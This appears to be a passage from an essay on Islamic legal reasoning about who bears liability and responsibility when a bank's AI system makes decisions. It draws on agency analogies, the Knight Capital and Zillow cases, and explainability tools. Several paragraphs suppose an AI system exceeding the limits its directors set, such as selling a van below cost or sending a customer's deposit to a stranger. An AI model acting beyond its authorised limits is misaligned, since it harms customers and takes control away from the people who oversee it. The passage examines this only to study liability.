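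These arrangements divide the money, but they do not show that anybody had the missing intention. Five men who each lay one plank where they are told may block a neighbour's path without any of them meaning to. But when a man slaughters another person's sacrifice, he and the owner between them intend everything that matters. A defender of the original argument could therefore say that the bank should make sure somebody understands the whole system and intends what it does. That is good advice about how to organise the bank's work, but it does not prove that such a person already exists.

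A system may also do things that nobody authorised. Suppose the bank tests a new system and finds that it sometimes exceeds the limits the directors set. If the officer starts it anyway, he cannot assume that his intention covers everything it does.

Zulkepli and colleagues give two examples of costly automation. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused transactions that the firm did not intend. In 2021 the property company Zillow lost more than 500 million dollars after its AI pricing system led it to agree to buy homes at inflated prices. Unlike Knight Capital, Zillow wanted its system to do what it did, which was to set prices, but the system did so badly. An agent who makes a poor bargain within his instructions has not exceeded his authority, so Zillow could not have disowned its purchases by claiming that the system had exceeded its authority.

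Saparwadi and colleagues give two answers on whether the user is liable when a system breaks its limits. They first say that the user may not be liable if the system acts against the constraints in its code, for instance because someone has hacked it. Later they hold the user liable even for bugs and prediction errors. They reach the stricter answer by comparing the system with a slave whose master has authorised him to trade. If the slave went beyond his permission, he could owe the debt himself and pay it after he was freed. A program owns nothing and will never be freed, so the victim bears the loss if the user does not pay.

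The two answers are easier to reconcile if one is about contracts and the other about compensation. Suppose the directors forbid the system to sell any van for less than the bank paid, and it sells one for a dollar. The bank can reasonably say it never consented to the sale. But if the system also sends the customer's deposit to a stranger, the bank owes her that money, whatever limits the directors set. If a hacker caused the transfer, he is the direct doer and should compensate her, though she may never find him.

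### A system with a will of its own

Hashemi Shahroudi attributed slaughter by machine to the operator only if no other will came between the operator and the result. This suggests that the more people credit an AI system with a will of its own, the less they can attribute its decisions to the bank.

The bank's customer can reply that people often act through others who have wills of their own. If you authorise a friend to buy a house for you, he decides how to bargain and when to accept, and you still own the house. A trained dog also chases what it wants to catch, yet the hunter may eat the game. So a person who sets an act in motion can remain connected to it even when a human with a full will or an animal pursuing a goal carries it out.

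A friend can act as someone's agent because he has reason, whereas a bank's AI system may be too independent to count as a simple tool but still lack the capacity of an agent. Saparwadi and colleagues admit that AI does not have the reason that jurists require in an agent. They argue that the requirement is meant to ensure that the agent can carry out his task, which an AI system often does better than a person. This explains only part of the requirement, because an agent also needs reason to recognize when he should stop. A man sent to buy ice for a wedding should stop if he hears that the wedding is off, and Saparwadi and colleagues themselves say that AI systems cannot act in unexpected situations.

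It may be simpler to drop the comparison with an agent and hold the bank responsible because it chose to use the system, profits from it and can switch it off. On this view, the system's greater independence does not excuse the bank. The less its staff can predict what the system will do, the more carefully they should test and limit it before using it. Saparwadi and colleagues likewise expect more care from someone who uses an autonomous system.

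The objection would be much stronger if an AI system had a will that the law recognised. Saparwadi and colleagues allow that jurists might have to revise their analogy if AI turned out to have consciousness equivalent to human reason. Such a system might share the blame for its decisions, as a human agent does. Until then, a bank should not tell its customers that the system made a decision if it would tell a judge that the system is only software.

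### Intending a decision and answering for it

A person can be liable for something he did not intend. For example, a sleeper who breaks a jar has to pay for it. A person can also intend a decision that someone else has to pay for. A bank officer who carefully approves a baker's request for a van intends its purchase, but the bank owes the dealer the price.

AbuTaleb and colleagues distinguish responsibility before God from liability that a court can enforce. A bank can pay what a court orders, but it is not a responsible agent whom God will judge, so its directors, officers and engineers must each answer to Him for what they did and what they neglected. Their answers may differ, for example if an engineer warned the directors about a fault and they decided to ignore it.

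The baker may also want an explanation. Zulkepli and colleagues recommend that institutions use methods such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a system's result. With one of these, an officer could tell the baker that her short trading history counted against her. This helps, but it only describes what lowered her score. Somebody at the bank still has to judge whether a short trading history is a good enough reason to refuse her, and change the decision if it is not. Whoever does this takes ownership of the refusal, even though nobody intended it when the system made it.
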